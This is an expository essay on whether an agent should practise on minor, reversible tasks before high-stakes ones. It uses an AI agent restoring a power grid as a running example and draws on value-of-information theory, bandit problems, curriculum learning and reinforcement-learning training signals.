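# Learning from minor tasks before high-stakes ones

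## The question and the terms it needs

An agent that faces a large problem can often either start on it at once or work first on smaller, related problems. Decision theory, machine learning research and the debate over how to release AI systems all contain arguments about which order is better. "Agent" here means anyone or anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, including people, organisations and AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

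Suppose an electricity company wants to use an AI agent to restore power after a regional blackout. Operators bring power stations back a few at a time and reconnect customers in blocks, because the grid can collapse again if they reconnect too many too soon. A blackout on that scale may happen once in decades. The company could give the agent this job now, or it could first have the agent forecast demand for one town, plan a repair crew's week, and restore supply to single streets after ordinary faults, with an engineer standing by to reverse any switch. What could the agent learn from the small jobs that would still help it during the blackout?

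The street faults are *minor tasks*, meaning that failure does little harm and someone can undo it. Restarting the region is a *high-stakes task*, meaning that failure does great harm or nobody can undo it. Many tasks fall between the two, and whether a task is minor depends partly on the circumstances. A switching error is minor while an engineer is watching and can reverse it within a minute, but not if the agent repeats it on four hundred streets before anyone looks.

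### Direct value and practice value

Restoring power to a street has direct value because the residents get their lights back, even if the agent forgets the job immediately afterwards. The job's value as practice depends on how it changes the agent's later work. A job can have one kind of value and almost none of the other. Repairing the five-hundredth identical fault helps its street as much as repairing the first did, but probably teaches the agent nothing. An exercise in a simulator restores no one's power, but can still be useful as practice. Play is an extreme case from nature. Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, describe activities that animals and people seem to pursue for their own sake and that build up knowledge and skills for later use.

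Arguments for small tasks sometimes rest on both kinds of value. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives several reasons for releasing its systems step by step. These include learning about safety and misuse, which counts as practice value, and giving people the benefits of AI, which does not.

A clean record on street faults might also lead the company to trust the agent more, though the agent may have learned nothing. But the learner need not be the agent. An AI model can finish a thousand jobs without any lasting change to itself while its developers learn from the results and build a better successor.

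### What practice produces

Practice can give an agent three things. The first is *skill*, the ability to do a kind of task well. The second is *knowledge of its own limits*, meaning knowing which tasks it can and can't do and how sure it should be. The third is a *better model of the world*, a more accurate picture of how its surroundings work and what its actions will cause.

Psychologists and roboticists who study curiosity already separate two of these. Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish "competence-based" drives, which concern learning skills, from "knowledge-based" ones, which concern acquiring information. Knowledge of one's limits needs a separate category, because an agent can know a lot about power grids and very little about how often it makes mistakes with them.

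A week of street faults could give the agent any one of the three without the others. If an engineer corrects its errors without telling it, the agent may get quicker at planning switch sequences but learn nothing about its error rate. If it fails at every fault in one old district, it may gain no skill but learn that it should leave that district to a person. Or it may find that the company's map shows a switch that a crew removed years ago, which improves its knowledge of the grid but not its skill or self-knowledge.

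A well-known medical case shows a similar separation in a human being, who got better at a task without knowing that he had. Brain surgery for epilepsy left the patient H.M. unable to remember events for long. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing it only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before. The case doesn't support the broader conclusion, which people have drawn from it, that skill and factual knowledge are separate. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. heard spoken instructions each time and could use them, and *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* attributes most mirror-reversal learning to deliberate strategy.

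Self-knowledge has two parts. The first, *calibration*, is the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. An agent that gives itself a 70% chance on each of a hundred jobs and completes seventy is well calibrated, even if it can't tell which thirty it will fail. The second part is the ability to tell those jobs apart in advance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measures the two separately. One of its set-ups shows what self-knowledge is worth when skill stays fixed. A language model is offered a series of coding contracts, each of which pays a dollar for success and costs a dollar for failure. The contracts are chosen so that the model has an even chance of being able to do each one. A model that accepts every contract breaks even on average, as does one that refuses them all. A model that could tell exactly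 which contracts it can fulfil would make an average of fifty cents per offer.

### Learning before deciding

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides, compared with deciding at once. It depends on the decision as much as on the information. Suppose the grid agent could test whether a gas-fired station can start up without outside power. The test has value for the agent's decision if a failure would lead it to begin the restoration somewhere else, but no value if the agent would begin at the hydroelectric dam and do nothing else differently whatever the result.

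*Exploration* means acting partly to learn, while accepting somewhat worse immediate results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as taking actions that don't look ideal on present information but that help the agent learn about its environment. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Exploration is different from working on minor tasks, since an agent can explore in the middle of a high-stakes task or do a minor task by routine without exploring.

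### Carrying lessons from one task to another

A *curriculum* is an order of training tasks, usually from easier to harder. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with Quick Chess, a set of games that leads children up to chess. The first game uses only pawns on a five-by-five board. The second adds the king and the aim of keeping it alive. Later games add more pieces and larger boards until the child is playing chess. A curriculum need not be a single sequence, since one task can build on several earlier ones, as a university course can have several prerequisites.

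A curriculum is useful only if learning one kind of task affects performance on another. This effect is called *transfer*, and it can be good, bad or absent. For example, a child who learned to rush every pawn forward on the pawn board might have to unlearn the habit once there is a king to protect.

Whether transfer is worthwhile also depends on whether time spent on the practice tasks counts. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish "weak" transfer, which leaves that time out, from "strong" transfer, which counts it. Suppose the grid agent needs four months to learn blackout restoration directly, but only two if it has first spent three months on street faults. Practice then saves two months by the weak measure but adds a month by the strong one. The strong measure matters to someone who must have the agent ready by a fixed date, though someone who mainly fears a failed restoration may accept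 the extra month if the practised agent is also more reliable.

The most common threat to transfer is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it later meets. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives a statistical definition, in which the training cases and the later cases come from different probability distributions. If an agent has trained in several settings, there is a shift when the new setting differs from all of them, so varied practice narrows the gap but does not necessarily close it. The difference can be tiny. In one simulated world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent learns to get past a lake of lava to a goal using a bridge, then has to do it again with the bridge moved by one square.

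An agent may cope perfectly well with a shift. When it doesn't, Bengio and colleagues call the result an "out-of-distribution failure". Amodei and colleagues want a system in changed conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. An agent that loses its skill in the new situation but can still detect its poor performance can stop and ask for help, so losing both abilities is much worse.

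### Difficulty, stakes and novelty

A problem can be "small" or "large" on at least three scales, which people often treat as one. *Difficulty* is how much ability a task requires. *Stakes* are how bad the consequences of failure would be and whether anyone could undo them. *Novelty* is how different the task is from anything the agent has met.

A task's stakes and difficulty can vary separately. Amodei and colleagues mention, while making a different point, a button that cuts electrical power to a million houses. Deciding not to press it takes no great talent, although the stakes are enormous. A chess problem can be hard even though a wrong answer harms nobody. Difficulty and novelty can also vary separately. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space*, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) had people press a key as moving dots crossed a line on a screen.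 Faster dots made the game harder. In one version, players could also ask for a new pattern of dots, which made the game newer without changing the dots' speed, the study's measure of difficulty.

Stakes also differ from risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of taking a sip from a newly bought bottle of water. If the water is poisoned, the drinker gets no second chance, but poison is so unlikely that nobody needs to worry.

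The distinction matters because different kinds of practice increase different things. A curriculum normally increases difficulty, often without changing the stakes. For example, nothing is lost when a simulated robot falls over, however hard the task. A company that lets its grid agent switch power for first a street, then a town, then a city is raising the stakes, though the switching may hardly get harder. Moving on to a regional blackout probably increases all three at once, since telephones are down and several power stations are out of action together. Doing well as one of the three increases is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well as another increases.

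Two terms from the AI debate are mainly about stakes. *Iterative deployment* means releasing AI systems in steps, so that lessons from each step shape the next. A step can be much smaller than a public launch. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it was limited use inside the company. A *first critical try* is the first attempt at a task where failure leaves no chance to try again. The phrase is prominent in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI ruin: a list of lethalities*, where the task is to make a dangerously capable AI safe.

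### Three answers, and where they part

One answer is to practise on minor tasks first. The agent can learn from them while mistakes do little harm, and early enough to change how it handles the high-stakes task.

Another is to start with the hardest or most important problem. Working on small problems leaves less time for the large one, and the small ones may never involve the obstacle that everything depends on.

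The remaining answer is that neither an agent nor its developers can rehearse the decisive task, however much they learn under safe conditions, because it differs from every rehearsal in the most important respect.

These answers can be compatible. A person can believe that nothing fully rehearses the decisive task and still want as much practice as possible, because partial preparation is better than none. Carlsmith separates two claims that are often made together: that people must get something right the first time, and that they can't learn enough beforehand from safer cases. He thinks the moon landing had to go right the first time, but that people could learn enough from safer cases beforehand.

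Much of the remaining disagreement is over a factual question, whether skill carries over from minor tasks to high-stakes ones by enough to justify the time spent. The case for practice depends on this, while those who would start with the hardest problem suspect that skill at small problems mostly doesn't transfer. Whether an agent's ability to judge its own chances carries over is a separate question. An agent that judges its chances accurately on street faults might be badly overconfident in a blackout, and so go ahead when it should hand over to someone else.

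Another question is whether small failures predict large ones. A company can prevent the collapse of a region by studying a mishandled street if both have the same causes. But large failures may come from combinations that never occur on a single street, in which case a year without incident there is weak evidence that they won't happen.

Finally, the practice itself has to be safe, and a task described as minor may not be. The agent may explore in a way that does lasting damage, or its operators may misjudge how much harm failure would do. Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know when a first critical try is taking place, so developers could give an AI system a high-stakes task believing it was minor.

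## Practise first because information can change a later decision

What the grid company learns from a minor task can change what it does about the blackout. Decision theorists can calculate the value of such a lesson with a method that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out at length in their textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). The value can be large, but it is zero more often than one might expect.

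### What a piece of information is worth

The method measures everything in *expected utility*. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Write P for probability and U(a, s) for the value of taking action a when the world is in state s. Someone who decides now can expect

max over a of [ Σ over s of P(s) × U(a, s) ]

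and someone who will see a result e before deciding can expect

Σ over e of P(e) × max over a of [ Σ over s of P(s given e) × U(a, s) ].

The value of the information is the expected payoff from deciding after seeing the result minus the expected payoff from deciding now. The two differ because someone who waits can pick a different action for each result, instead of one action to cover every case.

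In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) considers a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest competing bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its costs before bidding would raise that to 28/96, and learning the competing bid instead would raise it to 54/96. The range of the competing bid is only twice as wide as that of the costs, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much, because a company that knows it can control whether it wins.

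In this theory, the value of a clairvoyant's perfect information is the most that any real investigation can be worth. For the company's costs, that limit is 1/96, so the company shouldn't pay its accountants more than that to look into them. A minor task is also a real investigation, and its results are imperfect evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose the company has to decide whether its agent or its engineers will restart the region after the next blackout. Leaving the job to the engineers is worth 0. Using the agent is worth +100 if its model of the grid is sound and −200 if the model is unsound, because the restart then fails. The company puts the probability that the model is sound at 0.7, so using the agent without practising first has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. This is only slightly better than leaving the job to the engineers, since the break-even probability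 is two-thirds.

The company could first have the agent restore power to a street. Agents with sound models pass this test 90% of the time, and agents with unsound models pass it 30% of the time. In a hundred cases like this one, 63 agents would be sound and pass, 7 would be sound and fail, 9 would be unsound and pass, and 21 would be unsound and fail.

If the agent passes the minor task, the probability that the model is sound is 63/72, or 0.875, and going ahead is worth 62.5. If it fails, the probability is 7/28, or 0.25, and going ahead would be worth −125, so the company leaves the job to its engineers and gets 0. The agent passes 72% of the time, so practising first is worth 0.72 × 62.5 = 45. Going ahead at once is worth 10, so the minor task is worth 35.

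All of that gain comes from avoiding losses in the cases where the agent fails in practice. A company that goes ahead regardless makes an average of 10, because it gains 45 from the cases where the agent would have passed and loses 35 from the cases where it would have failed. Practice lets it keep the 45 and avoid the loss. Knowing for certain whether the model was sound would be worth 60, so practising on one street gives the company more than half of the most it could gain from any investigation.

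The result depends heavily on how often unsound agents pass:

| Unsound agents that pass | Probability of a sound model after a pass | Probability of a sound model after a failure | Decision after a failure | Value of the minor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.875 | 0.25 | Leave it to the engineers | 35 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.54 | Leave it to the engineers | 5 |
| 89% | 0.70 | 0.68 | Go ahead anyway | 0 |

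If unsound agents pass 89% of the time, the test is still slightly informative, because a failure lowers the probability that the agent is sound from 0.70 to 0.68. But 0.68 is above two-thirds, so the company would go ahead whatever the result. The test's value reaches zero when unsound agents pass a little over 88% of the time. A street job that nearly every agent completes is therefore close to useless as a test, however much it resembles the high-stakes job.

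The test's value also depends on the company's starting opinion. If the company began at 0.5, it would leave the job to the engineers, and the original test would be worth 15 because a pass would change that decision. If it began at 0.95, the same test would be worth nothing because one failure wouldn't be enough to stop it from using the agent. A company that is wrongly confident in its agent will therefore calculate that practice is pointless, even though it needs the information most.

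Two tests can be valuable together even when neither is worth anything alone. At 0.95, two failures in a row would stop the company, so a pair of independent street jobs is worth about 4. Howard found a smaller effect of this kind in his bidding problem, where knowing both unknowns was worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Judging a programme of practice only by what the next exercise will contribute can therefore be a mistake.

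### Good's theorem

A free test can have zero value, as in the last row of the table, but under standard assumptions its value can't be negative. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967 in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on all the evidence about a racehorse to one based on only some of it, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of Good's answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage.

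The proof works because a person who looks at the evidence can still ignore it. They can take whatever action would have been best without looking, and do exactly as well on average. They can also choose a plan that depends on the result, such as going ahead after a pass and stopping after a failure. These extra options can't make the best plan worse, and they make it better unless one action is best after every possible result, which is why the test at 89% is worth nothing.

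In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare choosing whether to run a test before making a decision to a government choosing income tax rates. The government could impose the best single system on all fifty American states, or give each state the system that raises incomes most there. The tailored scheme does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well in total. Each state corresponds to a possible result of the test.

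Good's theorem is about averages, so a particular piece of true information can still leave someone worse off. In 1967, Howard returned to his example of a bidding company and calculated a 7/32 chance that learning its own costs would reduce its profit, for instance by leading it to bid lower than it needed to. A sound agent could similarly happen to fail on the street, and the calculation of 35 already allows for that.

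### When many decisions follow

The earlier someone learns a lesson in a series of decisions, the more of those decisions it can improve. Statisticians study this with a problem called the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, describe a gambler who repeatedly chooses between several machines with unknown chances of winning. The gambler can play the machine with the best record so far or try a less familiar one that might be better. Doctors face the same choice when they see a series of patients and have several treatments available.

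John Gittins and a colleague found that the gambler can solve this by giving each machine a score, the *Gittins index*, and always playing the machine with the highest one. Future winnings count for less, discounted by a fixed factor each round. To find a machine's index, the gambler considers every possible rule for when to stop playing it and, for each rule, divides the expected discounted winnings by the expected discounted number of plays. The index is the highest of these ratios. It is also the sure payment per round that would make the gambler indifferent between taking the payment and trying the machine.

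Suppose a gambler knows nothing about a machine that pays 1 or 0, so every chance of winning from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The machine's average payout is 0.5. If each round counts for three-quarters as much as the one before, its index is 0.6211, according to Gittins's values, reprinted in *Gittens Index* (2019). The gambler should therefore give up a sure 0.6 per round to try a machine that pays 0.5 on average.

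A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the gambler tries the machine once, keeps playing it forever if it pays, and otherwise goes back to a sure payment of x. A win raises the machine's average payout to two-thirds. Each round counts for 0.75 as much as the one before, so an endless run of rounds is worth four times its first round. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 4 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 4x = 1.5 + 1.5x. Taking the sure payment from the start is worth 4x, and the two are equal when x is 0.6. The gambler can do slightly better by being free to drop the machine later, which accounts for the remaining 0.0211.

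The try-once plan's break-even point rises as future rounds count for more. It is about 0.56 if each round counts for half as much as the one before, and about 0.64 if each counts for nine-tenths as much. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows that for an extremely patient gambler, the index is close to the highest average payout the machine could plausibly have. But even with the best strategy, a gambler doesn't learn everything. Chakravorty and Mahajan note that a gambler who follows the index eventually settles on one machine forever, and that it may be the wrong one.

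Practising on minor tasks does not always become more valuable as the high-stakes task comes up more often, because the company can also learn from the high-stakes task itself. Suppose the company expects several blackouts, and the first restart will show for certain whether the agent's model is sound. If it isn't, the company loses 200 once and never uses the agent again. With two blackouts ahead, the original street test is worth 28 instead of 35. With six or more it is worth nothing, because the company would try even an agent that had failed on the street, risking one bad loss for the chance of a long run of gains.

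The opposite happens if the company must commit before it sees any results. If it must decide on the same day whether to give the same agent ten regions, practice is worth 350. So repetition strengthens the case for minor tasks when the lessons of the high-stakes task come too late to use, or when the harm from its failures outweighs the value of its lessons.

### Keeping a choice open

Chakravorty and Mahajan explain that Gittins's simple rule works partly because no choice in the standard bandit problem is irrevocable. The gambler can always return to a machine later and find it unchanged, but many high-stakes tasks don't allow this.

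In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. People who leave a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but they can't restore the wild valley once they have flooded it. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, they should set a higher bar for developing now, even if they don't dislike risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion that year, showing that people will choose irreversible projects too often if they replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and then calculate as though nothing were uncertain.

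In the grid example, suppose that handing the region over to the agent means removing the manual controls, which the company could never afford to reinstall. Keeping the controls until it has seen the street test is worth 45. If the company overlooks this option and compares only handing over now, worth 10, with never handing over, worth 0, it will mistakenly remove the controls. Keeping the choice open is worth 35 more than handing over now, the same as the value of the information. The company should be willing to pay up to that amount to maintain the controls until the test is done.

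Keeping a choice open has this kind of value only if the company will learn something more before it decides. A company that keeps its manual controls for ten years but runs no tests has the expense of maintaining them and learns nothing that would help it choose well. The argument also doesn't always favour waiting, because waiting can close off a choice too. If the engineers who could install the agent will leave next month, practising until then means losing the chance to have them install it, and the company has to compare that loss with the loss of its manual controls.

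### Preferring the less-tested option

In her 2019 chapter *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argues that when two options have equal expected value, we should prefer to invest in the one with less evidence behind it, because we will learn more from it. Most people would do the reverse with drugs, choosing a well-tested one over a barely tested one that seemed equally good.

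In *The Moral Value of Information*, Askell (2017) compares a coin that has never been tossed with one that has been tossed a million times and landed heads about half the time. The estimated chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but five heads in a row should change the estimate considerably for the first coin and hardly at all for the second. Askell calls an estimate that new evidence would barely change *resilient*. Information is usually more valuable when estimates are less resilient, because it is more likely to change what someone does.

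Askell's main example involves drugs that cost $100 per patient. The established drugs give an average of five extra years of life. A new drug gives either two years or ten, with equal probability, so its average is six and doctors are already prescribing it. A $5,000 trial would show which figure is right. If the new drug gives only two years, doctors will switch back and each patient will gain three years, so the trial is worth an average of 1.5 years per future patient. The same money would buy fifty treatments, or 300 years of life, which the trial would match after 200 patients. (Askell's talk says 2,000, which appears to be a slip.) A further trial of the established drugs would be worth almost nothing.

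The argument is sound within limits, several of which Askell states. Exploring is worthwhile when there is real uncertainty, when people can use the answer many times, and when getting it takes few resources and the delay does little harm. Someone with cars driving towards them should not stop to gather information. If the world may be close to nuclear war or a climate disaster, it may be better to act directly and do the research later.

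The premise of equal expected value also needs care. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell complained that expected-value calculations seem to treat a wild guess like a well-grounded estimate. Askell's answer is to start with a sceptical view of untested drugs, so that a drug with one spectacular trial result has an expected benefit of only six years. Someone who skips that step will overestimate poorly tested options, and will then add the value of the information to that inflated estimate.

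Investing in an option can mean trying it on a small scale first, as when doctors test a drug on a few patients before they give it to everyone. If the company has two agents, each with a 0.7 chance of being sound, and has tested one far more thoroughly, Askell's reasoning is a good argument for giving the next street job to the less-tested one, but not for giving it the region. If there were only one restart and nothing to decide afterwards, the lesson would be useless, and if a failed restart ruined the company, nobody would be left to apply it.

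### When looking first can do harm

Good's theorem concerns free evidence, and Ahmed and Salow stress that evidence is free only if gathering it uses no money or time and rules out no other opportunity. Practice is never free in this sense, so the company has to subtract the cost of each job from the value of what it would learn. In the original example, a second street job of the same kind would add only 6.3 to the 35 from the first. If each job costs 10 and there is time for two at most, the company should do one.

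The theorem also assumes that people know what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with sixty unmarked positions and a hand that a person can place only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, a glance shows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the glance makes "even" more likely, though the truth is odd. At every even position, a glance likewise makes "odd" more likely. Someone who looks and then bets on the likelier answer will lose every time, and would do better not to look or bet. Critics may reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, and the question is still open. Ahmed and Salow advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking helps to do that. This advice suits practice rather well, since the street job is useful if it makes the decision about the region depend on whether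 the agent's model is sound.

A different problem arises for people who use a range of probabilities, such as "between 0.2 and 0.8", as some philosophers think a rational person should when evidence is poor. Good acknowledged in 1974 that this could undermine his theorem. Suppose the company is sure that the probability that the agent is sound is 0.7. It then receives a free report on the agent from an inspector who is either always right or always wrong. The company has no idea which, so it allows every probability from 0 to 1 that the inspector is right. Whether the report is good or bad, the probability that the agent is sound could now be anything from 0 to 1. If the company judges each option by its worst case, it will leave the job to its engineers and lose the 10 it could have had by not reading the report.

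One response is to use a single probability instead of a range. Askell suggests that people who are reluctant to name a probability may have a precise one that they expect to change soon. If the company gave the inspector an even chance of being right, the report would leave its probability at 0.7. Another response is to decide in advance what to do after each report and stick to it, since the plan of going ahead whatever the report says is still worth 10.

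The theorem still holds under ordinary risk aversion, though it becomes harder to say how much the information is worth. A person who would rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 may get less from the second $50 than from the first, and utilities can reflect that. Raiffa and Schlaifer measured the value of information by the increase in expected utility, whereas Howard later used the highest price the decision-maker should pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the increase in expected utility for comparisons where attitudes to risk matter.

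The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a more radical kind of risk aversion, in which people may rationally give extra weight to bad outcomes as such. A simple version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that far. If the company is 85% confident that its agent is sound, going ahead at once scores −200 + 0.85² × 300, or about 17. Suppose it first uses the weak street test, which 80% of unsound agents pass, and will hold back if the agent fails. It then has an 88% chance of avoiding the loss and a 76.5% chance of the full gain, for a score of −200 + 0.88² × 200 + 0.765² × 100, or about 13. Because testing first scores lower, by this rule the company should refuse the test even if it is free.

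Buchak accepts that conclusion. Evidence can mislead, and she thinks a person may reasonably want to avoid that risk. Critics see the conclusion as a reason to reject her theory. The problem would again disappear if the company could commit beforehand to going ahead whatever the result, because the test could then do it no harm. So even a cautious company has a practical reason to write down, before an exercise begins, which results will change its plans.

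The most serious problem with practising first is probably that the test can miss a fault nobody has thought of. Suppose a more doubtful company starts with a 0.6 probability that its agent is sound. Going ahead at once would be worth −20, so without practice it would leave the job to its engineers. It believes that unsound agents pass the street test 30% of the time, so it expects practice to be worth 30. But the fault in this agent's model appears only when several power stations are out of action together, a case nobody has considered, and on a single street an agent with the fault does as well as any other. The agent passes, and the company goes ahead. On average, practising first leaves the company with −18, when it would have had 0 without practice.

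This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which is about what the company expects given its own beliefs. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends the theorem to people who can't list in advance everything they might learn, provided they trust that the coming change in their beliefs will be genuine learning. In the case of the hidden fault, that trust is mistaken. A better reply is that practice can help people discover possibilities they had missed. For example, the agent might find that a switch on the company's map no longer exists. But practising on a street can reveal only surprises that can occur on a street.

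Finally, Good's proof assumes that looking changes nothing except the looker's beliefs. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of reading a crime novel's plot summary before choosing a book. The summary is free information, but it spoils the novel. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to make sure that it is dry, so it is already spent when he needs it.

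Practice usually changes the agent, often for the better. Suppose that whenever the grid agent fails on the street, the engineers can tell from the failure whether its model is unsound and, if so, repair it at no cost. The company still makes 45 from the agents that pass. It can now also go ahead with the 28% that fail, which are all sound after any repairs, and make another 28. The total is 73, which makes the minor task worth 63. A clairvoyant would be worth only 60, because knowing that an agent is unsound lets the company keep it away from the region but not use it there.

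## Practise first because harder skills are learned from easier ones

In the last example, the street job was worth more than a clairvoyant's advice because the engineers could use the agent's failures to repair it. An agent that learns for itself can improve from its failures without engineers. There is also a separate argument for minor tasks, which is that a learner often can't acquire a hard skill directly but can build it out of easier ones. If this argument is right, it is stronger than the first.

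Machine learning researchers have argued about whether to train on easy examples first since 1993, when the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The network failed when he included sentences with nested clauses from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported that similar networks could learn the whole language without the easy start, and usually learned it better that way. Yoshua Bengio and three co-authors made "curriculum learning" the standard name for the easy-first method in 2009. In one experiment, their network recognised varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles more accurately if it had first trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles.

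Researchers still disagree about whether the order of tasks matters, and about whether training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones. These are separate questions, because easy tasks might help even if a learner would do just as well with easy and hard tasks in random order.

### Why a learner needs some success

The best-understood reason for starting with easier tasks comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a learner tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Developers often train language models this way on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times. The training program scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward, then adjusts the model to make attempts with positive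 scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail every attempt in a batch of 16 with probability 0.999^16, or 98.4%. The computing time spent on those batches is wasted. At a success rate of 30%, over 99% of batches contain a success. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the general formula. If the success rate is p, the chance that the model learns nothing from a batch of 16, because all the attempts succeed or all fail, is p^16 + (1 − p)^16.

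| Success rate (p) | Batches of 16 with both successes and failures | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 0.010 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.210 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.250 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 0.090 |
| 99% | 14.9% | 0.010 |

The last column measures the strength of the learning signal. A success scores 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p, while a failure scores p below the average and happens with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and highest when it succeeds half the time. *LearnAlign* (2025) explains the product as combining how often the model has a success to learn from, p, with how much room it has to improve, 1 − p.

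In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the improvement from one training step can't exceed an amount proportional to p(1 − p). *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a different bound with the same peak. The curve is flatter in versions of GRPO that also rescale each batch's scores to a standard spread. Foster and colleagues think the rescaling removes the dependence on p altogether, whereas Mahrooghi and colleagues derive a limit proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). In both cases, the model still learns nothing from a batch of 16 failures. By Mahrooghi and colleagues' formula, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time offers up to 60% of the maximum signal, instead of the 36% given by p(1 − p).

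Easier tasks give the learner some successes to learn from. Suppose restarting a simulated region takes five steps, and an untrained agent has an independent one-in-four chance of getting each step right. It will complete all five about once in 1,000 attempts. If it practises the steps separately, it succeeds in a quarter of its attempts from the start. Once it gets each step right 90% of the time, it can complete the whole restart 59% of the time, and can then keep learning from the full task.

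### Choosing the next task automatically

A problem that is too hard for a learner now may be about right later, so several research groups let a program choose the tasks as the learner improves. Foster and colleagues have the model make eight quick attempts at each problem in a large pool of maths problems, then train it on those with success rates closest to 50%. Their models matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and their final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. The saving in time was smaller because the quick attempts made each step longer, in one set-up increasing it from 220 seconds to 280.

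Mahrooghi and colleagues avoid the quick attempts by training a second, smaller model to predict how mixed the results on a problem will be. This raised final accuracy by about 3 to 4 points on the same hardware, across five models and over three million maths problems.

*Manifold Bandits* (2026) treats choosing a task like a gambler's choice between slot machines, where the payout is how much the learner can get out of the task. It compares the preference for medium difficulty to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the tasks a child can do with help but not yet alone.

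A success rate near half is only a rough sign that a task is worth practising. A learner that guesses coin tosses will be right half the time forever, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum although there is nothing to learn. An older approach avoids this by tracking *learning progress*, which is how quickly performance on a task is changing. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and two colleagues built a robot that tended to choose activities where its predictions were improving fastest, so it moved on from those it had mastered and those it couldn't predict at all. Tambet Matiisen and colleagues later had a program choose the tasks on which a learner's score was changing fastest in either direction, which sends the learner back to tasks it has started to forget. However, measuring a change takes many more attempts than measuring a success rate.

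### Whether the order matters

The evidence for fixing the order of tasks in advance is weaker than the evidence for choosing tasks to suit the learner. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed order on deduction, where it ought to work well because long arguments are made of short ones. Their problems included arithmetic stories with a known number of steps, and puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They trained six language models on the easier problems of each kind and tested them on harder ones, comparing five schedules with the same amount of training.

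No schedule was consistently better than a random order. One small Llama model solved 16% of six-step arithmetic problems before training, 87% after training in random order and 86% after training from easy to hard. On problems with eleven or more steps, it solved 3% before training, 27% after the random order and 28% after the easy-to-hard order.

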